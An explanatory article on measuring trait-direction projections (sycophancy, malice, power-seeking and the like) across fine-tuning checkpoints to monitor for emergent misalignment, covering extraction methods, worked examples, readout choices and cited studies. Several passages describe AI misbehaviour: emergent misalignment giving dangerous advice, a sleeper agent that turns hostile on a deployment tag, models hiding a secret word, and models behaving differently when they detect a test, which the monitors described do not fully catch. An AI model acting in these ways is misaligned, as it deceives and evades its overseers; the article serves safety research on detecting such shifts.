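# Design choices in tracking trait-direction projections across fine-tuning checkpoints

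## How a trait trajectory is computed

A trait trajectory is a curve that shows how far a language model's internal activity moves during fine-tuning along a direction associated with a character trait, such as sycophancy or malice. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller and usually specialised dataset. Developers save copies of the model during the run, and each copy provides one point on the curve. Safety researchers are the main users of these curves, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour well outside that task, and reading its activations takes far less computation than generating and grading answers at every saved copy. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that outside evaluators of closed models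 lack this access, so they must rely on behavioural tests.

### Tokens, layers and checkpoints

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

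In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) plainly explain this machinery and the hypothesis behind trait measurement, that directions in the residual stream represent meaningful properties. The projection of a token's vector onto such a direction indicates how strongly the property is present at that token and layer.

A model with 32 layers that reads a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 of these vectors, one per layer for each token. A trajectory keeps one number per checkpoint, so computing it means discarding or averaging nearly all of them. Attention runs only backwards, so the vector at each token reflects only the text up to that point, and the vector at the final prompt token reflects the whole prompt. In a chat model, this token usually belongs to the chat template (the fixed markers that show whose turn it is) rather than to the user's message.

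A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a given training step. Checkpoint 0 is the model before fine-tuning, usually already a chat model, and every later checkpoint is a tuned model. The weights differ between checkpoints, so the same tokens yield different vectors.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

The standard method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which gave trait directions their other common name. Lambert (2026) restates the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given a trait's name and a short description, a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. For each answer, the researcher averages the residual-stream vectors at a chosen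 layer over all the answer's tokens to get a single vector. The trait direction is the mean of the vectors from answers with the trait minus the mean of the vectors from answers without it. This method is called difference in means.

Researchers filter the model's answers before averaging, because a model instructed to be malicious may refuse or comply half-heartedly, and such answers would pull the "with trait" mean towards the other group. Sun and Zhang (2026) use the usual filter in *Persona Vectors in Games*, where they extract an altruism direction. They crossed 50 moral dilemmas with five altruistic and five non-altruistic prefixes, which gave 500 combinations, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. They kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii,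 Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also had the judge score coherence. They consider filtering necessary for getting a meaningful direction, especially at very early checkpoints, where the model barely writes fluent text.

*SYNC* (2026), which borrows the recipe to steer models towards several personas, justifies the averaging by arguing that the whole answer carries a persona, rather than any single token. Subtraction then cancels what the two answers to a question share, such as its topic. But if the malicious answers also tend to be shorter or cruder than the harmless ones, the difference in means will mix shortness and crudeness with malice. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on training with steering vectors, lists this entanglement among the known weaknesses of the approach, along with sensitivity to the choice of layer and the way the vector is built.

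In symbols, let $\bar h^{+}$ be the mean activation with the trait and $\bar h^{-}$ the mean activation without it, both at the same layer. The trait direction, scaled to length one, is

$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

Now take a set of measurement prompts, run them through checkpoint $k$, and let $\bar h_k$ be the mean activation over those prompts. The projection at that checkpoint is the dot product

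$$s_k = \bar h_k \cdot d$$

and the value that goes on the curve is the change since the original model:

$$\Delta s_k = s_k - s_0$$

Projecting the mean activation gives the same number as projecting each prompt's activation and averaging the results, because the dot product is linear. Projecting each prompt separately also keeps the spread across prompts, which is needed for an error bar. If $d$ is frozen, meaning that the researcher extracts it once from the original model and uses it at every checkpoint, the last formula becomes $(\bar h_k - \bar h_0) \cdot d$. The trajectory then depends only on how the mean activation has moved since the original model. If the researcher re-extracts the direction at each checkpoint, this simplification fails, and the curve can move because the direction changed.

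### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions instead of thousands. Two answers with the trait have activations (3, 5, 2) and (5, 5, 0), with mean (4, 5, 1). Two answers without it have (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), with mean (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and so $d$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A fine-tuning run then gives these readings on the measurement prompts:

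| Training step | Mean activation | Projection $s_k$ | Trajectory value $\Delta s_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 3) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | (2.5, 1.5, 3.5) | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 20 | (3, 3, 5) | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 | (3, 3, 9) | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Between steps 20 and 30, the activation moves by 4 units, further than in either earlier interval, but the curve stays flat because all of that movement is at right angles to $d$. In the first interval, training raises every coordinate by 0.5, a shift unrelated to the trait, yet the projection rises by 0.7. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that the trait changed unless we know how much an arbitrary shift of the same size would have raised the projection.

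The same movement can also produce different numbers depending on scaling. Sun and Zhang, for instance, project onto the raw difference in means without dividing by its length, which would make the value at step 20 equal 11 instead of 2.2. Dividing 2.2 by the length of the original model's mean activation (about 3.74) gives 0.59.

### Where the method came from

Lambert traces the idea back to Word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Applying the idea to language model activations is more recent. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which computes a vector from contrasting prompts and adds it to the activations while the model writes. This is now called steering. Rimsky and colleagues scaled it up in 2024 as contrastive activation addition, and Sun and Zhang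 describe both methods as background to the work of Chen and colleagues. Another line of research, representation engineering, used contrasting prompts to find directions for concepts such as honesty.

These methods were mostly used to control a model while it was running. Chen and colleagues automated the extraction, so that a plain-language description of a trait was enough to produce a direction, and they used the directions for measurement. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the work covered three main traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and four supplementary ones (optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour) in two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues used steering to check that the directions had a causal effect. Adding the evil direction made the models' answers malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice. Lambert adds that the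 projection at the final prompt token predicted how strongly the trait would show in the answer. The method built its directions from whole answers, but for this prediction it measured the projection at a token before the answer.

The important result for trajectories is Chen and colleagues' finding that changes along these directions predicted the personality shifts that fine-tuning produced. Emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset, made this finding urgent. Betley and colleagues had reported it in 2025, after models they fine-tuned to write insecure code gave dangerous advice in unrelated conversations.

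Beckmann and Butlin offer a simple mechanism by which a change in the weights can appear as movement along a trait direction. Many fine-tuning runs use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices alongside them. A LoRA adapter can learn to add one constant vector to the residual stream at every token. If that vector lies along a trait direction, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering, and the projection rises by the vector's length on every prompt. An actual run may shift some prompts a great deal and others hardly at all, and the mean projection would not distinguish this from a uniform shift.

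### The running example: a reading every ten steps

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended the comparison of models before and after fine-tuning into a protocol for monitoring whole runs. They specify nearly every design decision, so their study is the running example from here on.

Nghiem and colleagues extracted seven directions from each original model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each trait had five system prompts in favour and five against, and each prompt was paired with 30 questions, such as whether it is ever acceptable to lie, giving 150 activations on each side. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not have the model write answers at this stage. They read the activation at the final prompt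 token, so there was nothing for a judge to filter. This takes little compute, but the resulting direction separates two kinds of instruction rather than two kinds of conduct, so linking it to conduct requires separate evidence. They used a steering test for this, which also determined the layer for each model.

The seven directions overlap. The average absolute cosine between pairs of traits (1 for parallel or opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma. At a cosine of 0.42, a model that moved one unit purely along one direction would register 0.42 units on the other. Some of the overlap probably comes from the prompts. For example, one of the prompts against power-seeking tells the model to be "fully corrigible", which is a separate trait on the list. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat the seven readings as a joint set of coordinates and warn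 against taking each one as a clean measure of its trait.

At each checkpoint they ran 115 prompts that mention none of the traits: 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 adversarial ones in which a user presses for agreement. They averaged the activations at the final prompt token, projected the mean onto the seven frozen directions and subtracted the original model's projections. To compare models, they also divided these differences by the length of the original model's mean activation, because typical activation lengths differed between models by a factor of about 80.

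The four main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, read at layers 14, 14, 16 and 21. Each run trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for two passes over 1,000 examples, with a reading every 10 steps and 13 checkpoints in all. Seven datasets and three random seeds per model gave 84 runs and 1,092 checkpoints. Four of the datasets served for calibration:

- programming answers with deliberate security holes
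- a mostly harmless mixture with a small share of harmful requests that the assistant fulfils
- harmful medical advice
- school mathematics problems, as a benign control

The other three, held back for testing, contained risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. The number sequences came from earlier work on emergent misalignment but did not produce it in these models.

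The study needed a behavioural measure to predict from the activations. At every checkpoint, the model answered each of 72 open questions from Betley and colleagues once, including what it would wish for if it had one wish. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. After dropping refusals, stray code and incoherent text, Nghiem and colleagues calculated the share of answers with an alignment score below 30 and labelled a checkpoint dangerous if that share exceeded 6%. This measure is coarse, because even with all 72 answers counted, each bad answer adds 1.4 percentage points, and a fifth bad answer is enough to change the label. Nine of Mistral's checkpoints on the mathematics control also exceeded the threshold.

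To turn trajectories into warnings, Nghiem and colleagues used the calibration runs to fit a separate statistical model for each language model, which predicts the misalignment rate from the seven trajectory values. On the 468 held-back checkpoints, the best version missed 4 of 217 dangerous ones and raised 5 false alarms among 251 safe ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one, was 0.989. They also rebuilt the evil direction of Chen and colleagues from averaged answers and put it through the same procedure. That single direction reached an AUROC of 0.939, missing 8 dangerous checkpoints and raising 64 false alarms. The seven-trait profile did better, but the number of traits may not be the reason, because the two versions also differ in how the directions were made and in the prompts used for the readings. Kaplan has since applied the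 study's public code to two models fine-tuned on medical advice, and in both the internal readings rose with the share of harmful advice in the training data.

### The decisions

Other researchers have made nearly all of these choices differently, often for good reasons. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) studies models that reason in writing before they answer, and averages only over the tokens after the reasoning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the original and tuned models on the first few tokens of random text instead of on relevant prompts, and still finds traces of the training domain. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracts directions from the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward network, before these join the residual stream. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who followed a model through its initial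 training, extracted a new direction at each of 17 checkpoints, which they spaced more densely early on, where they expected the traits to form. They also scaled their steering by the typical activation length at the layer, because that length changed a lot during training.

| Decision | Nghiem and colleagues | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 115 fixed prompts, no answers | The model's own answers (Sun and Zhang); fixed answers, the same at every checkpoint; random text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*) |
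| Tokens | Final prompt token | Response mean (Sun and Zhang); only the tokens after the reasoning (*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*); first few tokens of a text |
| Layer | One per model, from a steering test | One layer taken from earlier work; several layers side by side; outputs of single components (*Steering at the Source*) |
| Source of the direction | Original model, frozen | Re-extraction at each checkpoint (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) |
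| Units | Change in projection, divided by the length of the original model's mean activation | Raw change in projection; projection onto a direction of any length (Sun and Zhang); multiples of the spread across prompts |
| Steps | Every 10 steps, 13 checkpoints per run | Start and end only; dense early and sparse later (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) |

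## Reading the model's own answers or a fixed text

Fine-tuning can raise a projection in two ways. The tuned model may write different answers (a text-driven shift). For example, a more flattering answer will usually project higher on a sycophancy direction in any model that processes it. The tuned model may also process the same words differently because its weights have changed (a weight-driven shift). A trajectory computed from each checkpoint's own answers combines both shifts.

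Training changes only the weights, so both shifts result from weight changes, but a researcher can learn different things from them. Anyone who has the tuned model's transcripts and a copy of the original model can compute the text-driven part. Computing the weight-driven part requires access to the tuned model's activations, and a change that has not yet affected the text could appear only in this part.

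### Splitting the shift

Let $s(m, t)$ be the mean projection when model $m$ reads text $t$, where reading means running the text through the model and projecting the activations. Write 0 for the original model and for its answers, and $k$ for checkpoint $k$ and its answers to the same prompts. If each model reads its own answers, the trajectory value is $s(k,k) - s(0,0)$. Adding and subtracting $s(0,k)$, the original model's reading of the new answers, gives

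$$\Delta s_k = \underbrace{[s(0,k) - s(0,0)]}_{\text{text-driven}} + \underbrace{[s(k,k) - s(0,k)]}_{\text{weight-driven}}$$

The text-driven bracket keeps the original model as the reader and swaps the answers. The weight-driven bracket keeps the new answers and swaps the reader. But we could just as well add and subtract $s(k,0)$, the tuned model's reading of the old answers:

$$\Delta s_k = \underbrace{[s(k,0) - s(0,0)]}_{\text{weight-driven}} + \underbrace{[s(k,k) - s(k,0)]}_{\text{text-driven}}$$

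Both equations are exact, and they can assign very different shares. Suppose the four readings are these:

| | Original model's answers | Tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reads | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Tuned model reads | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The total shift is 2.2. If we swap the text first, the weights account for 1.2 of it, or 55%. If we swap the model first, they account for 0.2, or 9%. The two estimates differ by $s(k,k) - s(k,0) - s(0,k) + s(0,0)$, which is 1.0 here. This difference, called an interaction, is the part of the shift that appears only when the tuned model reads its own answers.

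If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token, as in the simple LoRA mechanism that Beckmann and Butlin describe, it raises the projection equally on old and new text, and the interaction is zero. The interaction is positive if the adapter responds more strongly to flattering or reckless content, because the new answers contain more of it. Averaging the two orders gives one number for text and one for weights (1.5 and 0.7 in the example) but hides the interaction, so it's better to report all four readings.

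### The split in a reinforcement learning experiment

A student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course measured this split for sycophancy. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the user always says they believe a wrong answer. Training used a rank-32 LoRA adapter and 200 steps of GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The baseline run rewarded only correct answers. In the penalised runs, GPT-4.1-mini also scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how much it deferred to the user's belief, and the student subtracted a hundredth of that score from the reward.

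The sycophancy direction was extracted from the original model using Chen and colleagues' method, and the student measured projections onto it at layer 20 of 28. In a steering test, adding the direction at a strength of 2 raised judged sycophancy from 4 to 90 out of 100. After training, each model answered 200 held-out prompts, and the student compared its projection on each prompt with the original model's. The baseline run changed the mean projection by −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The penalised runs raised it by 0.29 and 0.22 with two random seeds, even though the judge's deference scores fell.

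To find out where the increase came from, the student had both models read the answers from the seed 0 run. The student repeated the check on another run, which added the projection to the reward as a second penalty alongside the judge's. Each figure below is a change relative to the original model reading its own answers.

| Run | Original model reads the new answers | Tuned model reads the new answers | Weight-driven part |
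|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy penalty, seed 0 | +0.32 | +0.29 | −0.03 |
| Sycophancy and projection penalties | −2.01 | −2.76 | −0.75 |

In the penalised run, essentially all of the shift was text-driven. The text-driven part slightly exceeded the total because the weight-driven part had the opposite sign. With the projection in the reward, about 27% of the drop was weight-driven.

That 27% is odd because the student computed the projection penalty during training with the adapter switched off. The original model did the reading, so only a change in the text could raise the reward, yet a weight-driven shift still appeared. Perhaps a model has to be in a different internal state to write text that scores lower on the direction, and that state also appears when the tuned model rereads its own answers, but the experiment doesn't test this.

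The results come from one model, one trait and one task. The student trained the penalised condition with two seeds and the other conditions with one, and reported the split for only two runs. The original model's projections had a standard deviation of 2.22 across prompts, so +0.29 is about 0.13 standard deviations and −2.76 is about 1.2. The shift in the penalised runs also grew with depth. The write-up describes the extraction inconsistently, once as an average over answer tokens and once as the last token only. The student computed the split in only one order, and without running the tuned model on the original answers, we can't say whether 27% would hold in the other order. All measurements compare the start of training with the end, so they don't show whether the shares changed in between.

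### Evidence from supervised fine-tuning

No supervised fine-tuning study appears to have published the same split for a trait projection. Several studies do provide good evidence of weight-driven shifts, because they hold the text fixed, so any movement must come from the weights. The drift that Nghiem and colleagues used to predict misalignment is entirely weight-driven, since every checkpoint processed the same prompts.

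Such shifts can also cause misbehaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers measured how fine-tuning changed the activation at the last token of each training query and averaged the change over the training data. They then added this average shift, layer by layer, to the original model's activations while it processed queries from a different domain. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random vector did.

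*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar measurement on GPT-4o. The researchers ran the same examples through the original and fine-tuned models, averaged the activations over all tokens and took the difference. Instead of trait directions, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The increase in one feature, which they named "toxic persona", perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the fine-tuning datasets they examined. So we shouldn't assume that the weight-driven part is near zero in supervised training on harmful data, as it was in the Stanford run. Its size relative to the total when each model reads its own answers remains unknown.

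*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, preliminary work by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, is the most similar to the full split. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then to repeat a hostile phrase. They started with a dictionary of 256,000 features learned from the original model and retrained the dictionary along two paths, each with two steps. One path introduced the sleeper agent's data and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They then measured how far each feature's direction rotated in the final step of each path.

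On both paths, 169 features rotated strongly, with a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Either path alone left the features of interest mixed with unrelated ones. The study varies the training data rather than the model's own answers, so it doesn't divide a projection's change into shares, but its results are a practical reason to run both orders.

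### Own answers, fixed answers or prompts alone

The split also shows what the three common readouts measure. Reading each checkpoint's own answers measures the total shift. Having every checkpoint read the original model's answers measures only the weight-driven part, calculated by swapping the model before the text. Reading only the prompts also measures a weight-driven shift, but at tokens before the answer begins.

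Reading the model's own answers covers the most and is the natural choice for studying what the model is like in use. It also picks up changes in the text that are unrelated to the trait. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained too long on code began to answer many unrelated questions with code. The projection of such an answer may shift a lot, but that would be little evidence of a change in malice.

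Answer length causes a less visible problem, because it can change the average projection even when the projection at each position stays the same. Suppose the projection is 1 on the first 50 tokens of every answer and 3 on all later tokens. If fine-tuning shortens the answers from 200 tokens to 100, the average falls from 2.5 to 2.0. The split counts this fall as text-driven, so a text-driven shift needs a check on length and format before anyone interprets it as a change in character.

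Sampled answers are also noisy, because the same model writes something different each time. In the penalised Stanford run, the reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.08 with 200 prompts. With 20 prompts it would have been about 0.26, nearly as large as the shift itself. Drawing more answers to the same few prompts helps less than it seems to, because answers to one prompt are correlated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore treats the prompt as the unit of analysis, since counting the answers as independent would inflate the sample size.

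This readout takes a moderate amount of computation, most of it spent writing the answers, because a model can read a finished answer in a single pass. In the Stanford project, evaluating five conditions on 200 prompts each took about 15 minutes, including the judge's scoring, while a training run took about four hours. At that rate, 13 checkpoints would add about 40 minutes. Once the answers exist, having the original model read them too takes little extra computation, so anyone who uses this readout can easily get the split as well.

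**Fixed answers.** Feeding a model a prewritten answer is called teacher forcing. It removes sampling noise and length differences from the comparison between checkpoints, and it takes one forward pass per answer. However, it can't detect new things the model has started to write, and the results depend on where the answers come from. The original model's answers may contain few passages that would trigger the new behaviour, while a misaligned model's answers contain many but would never have been written by early checkpoints.

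Evidence on how well fixed answers track behaviour comes from output probabilities rather than projections. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. When the models wrote freely, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned. On ten validation pairs of fixed answers, fine-tuning raised their preference for the misaligned answer over the aligned one by a mean of 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. The fixed answers, which all came from the medical model, showed misalignment in all three models, but the financial model's shift was barely larger than the others'.

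Nadaf's results are more troubling, because fine-tuning of any kind apparently made a fixed set of misaligned answers more likely. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of bad data from four domains and, separately, on a harmless mixture of the same size and spread. The log-probability of the fixed answers rose by 128 units after the bad data and by 115 after the harmless data. Yet when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad data and only 1.0% after the harmless data. It is not known whether projections on fixed answers are affected as much, but a control run on harmless data seems essential when using them.

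Nadaf also used fixed text to build directions. He had the original model read each response twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker. Because the response tokens were identical, the difference in activations can't reflect differences in length or wording, as it can with the usual method. Adding the resulting directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%, so the directions do affect behaviour.

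Reading activations from the prompts alone takes the least compute. Nghiem and colleagues generated no text for this readout, whereas each answer in their behavioural test could run to 600 tokens. Repeated readings agree, so the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts. Nghiem and colleagues also preferred activations to answers because a model may behave well when it notices that it is being tested. Using activations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model that recognises a test prompt may also process it differently. Their guarantees don't cover evaluation-aware behaviour.

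A prompts-only reading can detect a disposition that rarely shows in the text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was malicious, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But a prompts-only reading can't detect anything that develops over the course of the answer. It may well have missed the shift in the penalised Stanford run, where the tuned model and the original gave almost the same readings on the new answers.

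| Readout | What it detects | What it misses or mixes in | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint's own answers | Text-driven and weight-driven shifts together | Mixes in length, format and sampling noise; needs a second reader to separate text from weights | Generation, then one pass per answer |
| One fixed set of answers | Weight-driven shift on that text | Misses new behaviour in the model's own writing; depends on whose answers they are | One pass per answer |
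| Prompts alone | Weight-driven shift before the answer starts | Misses whatever develops during the answer | One short pass per prompt |

Saving every checkpoint's answers and collecting all four readings is probably the best choice for a study that has the resources. Reading prompts alone is a sensible default for frequent monitoring.

### Neutral or trait-eliciting questions

All three readouts need a set of questions, which can either invite the trait or be unrelated to it. The choice matters a lot for behavioural tests. Nadaf points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

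Activations show a similar pattern. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the average reading on any single prompt from the misalignment test could accurately classify a model as aligned or misaligned, and these prompts separated the models better than unrelated instructions did. The researchers also took readings on the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could do without knowing what misbehaviour to look for. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most.

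Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, varied the questions more systematically, but they looked for a hidden word rather than a trait. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hold a secret word such as "leaf" without saying it, and subtracted the original model's mean activation from the tuned model's on the same kinds of prompt. They then converted this difference into vocabulary scores and checked how highly the secret word ranked. In models trained to give clues, the word stood out clearly on requests for a hint. The signal was weaker on unrelated requests, and for models trained to refuse, some readings were close to chance. Part of the contrast may come from the text itself, because they measured activations on the models' own responses, and a hint about a leaf is already text about leaves.

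Eliciting questions therefore give a stronger signal, but they reveal less about how widely the trait has spread. If a model has become more sycophantic only when users ask for praise, its projection will shift on those questions and not on others. Emergent misalignment is a concern because the change reaches unrelated conversations, and a shift on neutral questions is better evidence of that.

The measured shift also depends on how similar the questions are to the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) hypothesizes that fine-tuning changes a model's response to a question more when the original model represents that question similarly to the training prompts. If so, readout questions with a lot of medical content would make a medical fine-tune look more drastic than a financial one, even if both had changed the model's character equally. Researchers could check for this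 before training by comparing the original model's activations on the readout questions and the training prompts.

Averaging over a mixed set of questions can hide such differences. Nghiem and colleagues describe their 115 prompts as neutral, but 15 of them press the model to agree, which makes them eliciting questions for sycophancy. If the sycophancy projection rose by 1 on those 15 and stayed constant on the other 100, the mean would rise by only 0.13, the same as if the projection had risen by 0.13 on all 115. Plotting each category of question separately would distinguish the two cases without new measurements.

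## Which tokens are read and how they are averaged

For a prompt and its answer, a model produces one vector per token at the chosen layer, and researchers must choose which of these vectors to project. They use five options: the final prompt token, the average over all prompt tokens, the average over the last few prompt tokens, the first answer token, and the response mean, which is the average over the whole answer. They make this choice once when extracting the direction and again when reading the checkpoints, and the two choices don't always match.

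### What each position can reflect

Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vectors at prompt tokens don't depend on the answer. If a model samples ten answers to the same prompt and two are malicious, the vector at the final prompt token is the same all ten times, and no projection of it can separate the malicious answers from the others. The projection may still reflect the model's disposition, meaning how likely it was to write a malicious answer. Projections at answer tokens measure a property of the particular answer.

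The model computes the first token of its answer from the vector at the **final prompt token**, so information about how to begin has to reach that position by the last layer. Information that matters only later in the answer doesn't have to, because later tokens can attend to the whole prompt. The final prompt token is usually a template token that is the same for every prompt, so differences between the vectors at that position come from the context.

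Nghiem and colleagues read this token after adding the template text that opens the assistant's turn. One of their models, Gemma 2, has no slot for a system prompt, so they put each trait instruction in a user message, followed by a scripted reply in which the assistant agrees to follow it, and then the question. Every prompt still ends the same way, but Gemma's context also contains this agreement, which could affect its trait directions.

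An **average over all prompt tokens** includes vectors from before the model has processed the full question. During extraction it also includes the words of the system prompts, so a malice direction would partly capture differences in wording between the malicious and harmless instructions. During measurement, if every prompt starts with the same 20 tokens of template and system prompt, followed by a 20-token question, half of the averaged vectors are identical across prompts and contain nothing about the question.

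Averaging over the **last few prompt tokens** avoids most of this. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight to train linear classifiers to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The prompts had no chat template, so the window covered the last words of the request, and Tsatsos did not tune its size. In a chat format, the same window would include template tokens, whose number varies between models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that this variation can change the best position for extracting a vector. If one model's template adds five tokens after the user's message and another's adds two, a window of eight covers three tokens of the request in the first and six in the second.

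Tsatsos's results also show how much a prompt's wording can contribute to such readings. On a test set that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 across four models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On a second set, they reached 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for text alone, and flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that merely sounded harmful. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint holds the wording constant, but a direction extracted at prompt tokens may still partly track alarming words.

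The **first answer token** is the earliest position that depends on what the model writes. People can easily confuse it with the final prompt token, whose vector the model uses to choose the first answer token. The first answer token gets its own vector only when the model processes it in the next step. That vector depends heavily on which word the token is, so if fine-tuning changes the usual opening from "I" to "Sure", the projection can jump because of that one word.

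A **response mean** averages over every token of the answer, so the answer's topic, style and length all affect it. The instructions also affect it, because answer tokens attend to the prompt. Nadaf's directions depend on this effect because they are taken from identical answers under different system prompts.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extracted directions for ten human values from activations averaged over each response, once with a system prompt telling the model to prioritise the value and once with an empty system prompt. The two directions for each value partly overlapped. The part unique to the prompted direction strengthened compliance with instructions in general, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. So if fine-tuning makes a model more obedient, its projection on a direction extracted with system prompts may rise without any change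 in the trait.

### Averaging over answers of different lengths

There are two ways to average over a set of answers. Let answer $i$ have $n_i$ tokens with activations $h_{i,t}$, and let there be $N$ answers. The first rule averages within each answer and then across answers:

$$\bar h_{\text{per answer}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} h_{i,t}$$

The second pools all the tokens:

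$$\bar h_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} h_{i,t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i}$$

Suppose one answer has 20 tokens and a mean projection of 4, and another has 180 tokens and a mean projection of 1. Averaging per answer gives 2.5. Pooling all the tokens gives (20 × 4 + 180 × 1) / 200 = 1.3, because the long answer supplies 90% of them. Now suppose that after fine-tuning the first answer grows to 180 tokens but keeps its mean projection of 4. The per-answer average stays at 2.5, but the pooled average rises from 1.3 to 2.5, even though neither answer's mean projection changed.

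If $p_i$ is the mean projection of answer $i$ and $\bar n$ the mean length, the gap between the two rules is

$$\text{pooled} - \text{per answer} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, p)}{\bar n}$$

Before fine-tuning, the covariance in the example is −120 and the mean length is 100, so the difference between the rules is −120/100 = −1.2. The rules agree whenever length and projection are uncorrelated. Assuming they are uncorrelated is risky for traits such as sycophancy, because flattery may well make an answer longer.

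Han and colleagues average over the tokens in each answer first, then across answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* does the same, so that every pair of answers counts equally regardless of length. Other papers don't specify which method they use. For example, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* defines its average over the response tokens of a whole set of answers, which could mean averaging within each answer first or pooling all the tokens.

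Averaging per answer seems the better default, since the prompt is normally the unit of analysis. However, it gives a five-word refusal the same weight as a long essay, even though the refusal's mean is noisier. Under either rule, an answer's length still affects its mean if the projection changes as the answer goes on.

A researcher can also measure how a trait changes over the course of an answer instead of averaging over the whole answer. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* plots similarity to several personas against relative position in the response, so an average over many responses can show whether a persona appears at the start or builds up. The plot uses a softmax, which rescales the similarities into shares that sum to one, so one persona's curve can fall just because another's rose. When comparing checkpoints, averaging the projections within each tenth of the answer, without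 a softmax, would avoid this.

### Directions and readings from different positions

For their predictions, Chen and colleagues compute directions from response means but take readings at the final prompt token. This mismatch is attractive in practice because the direction comes from what the model wrote, and reading each checkpoint requires no generation.

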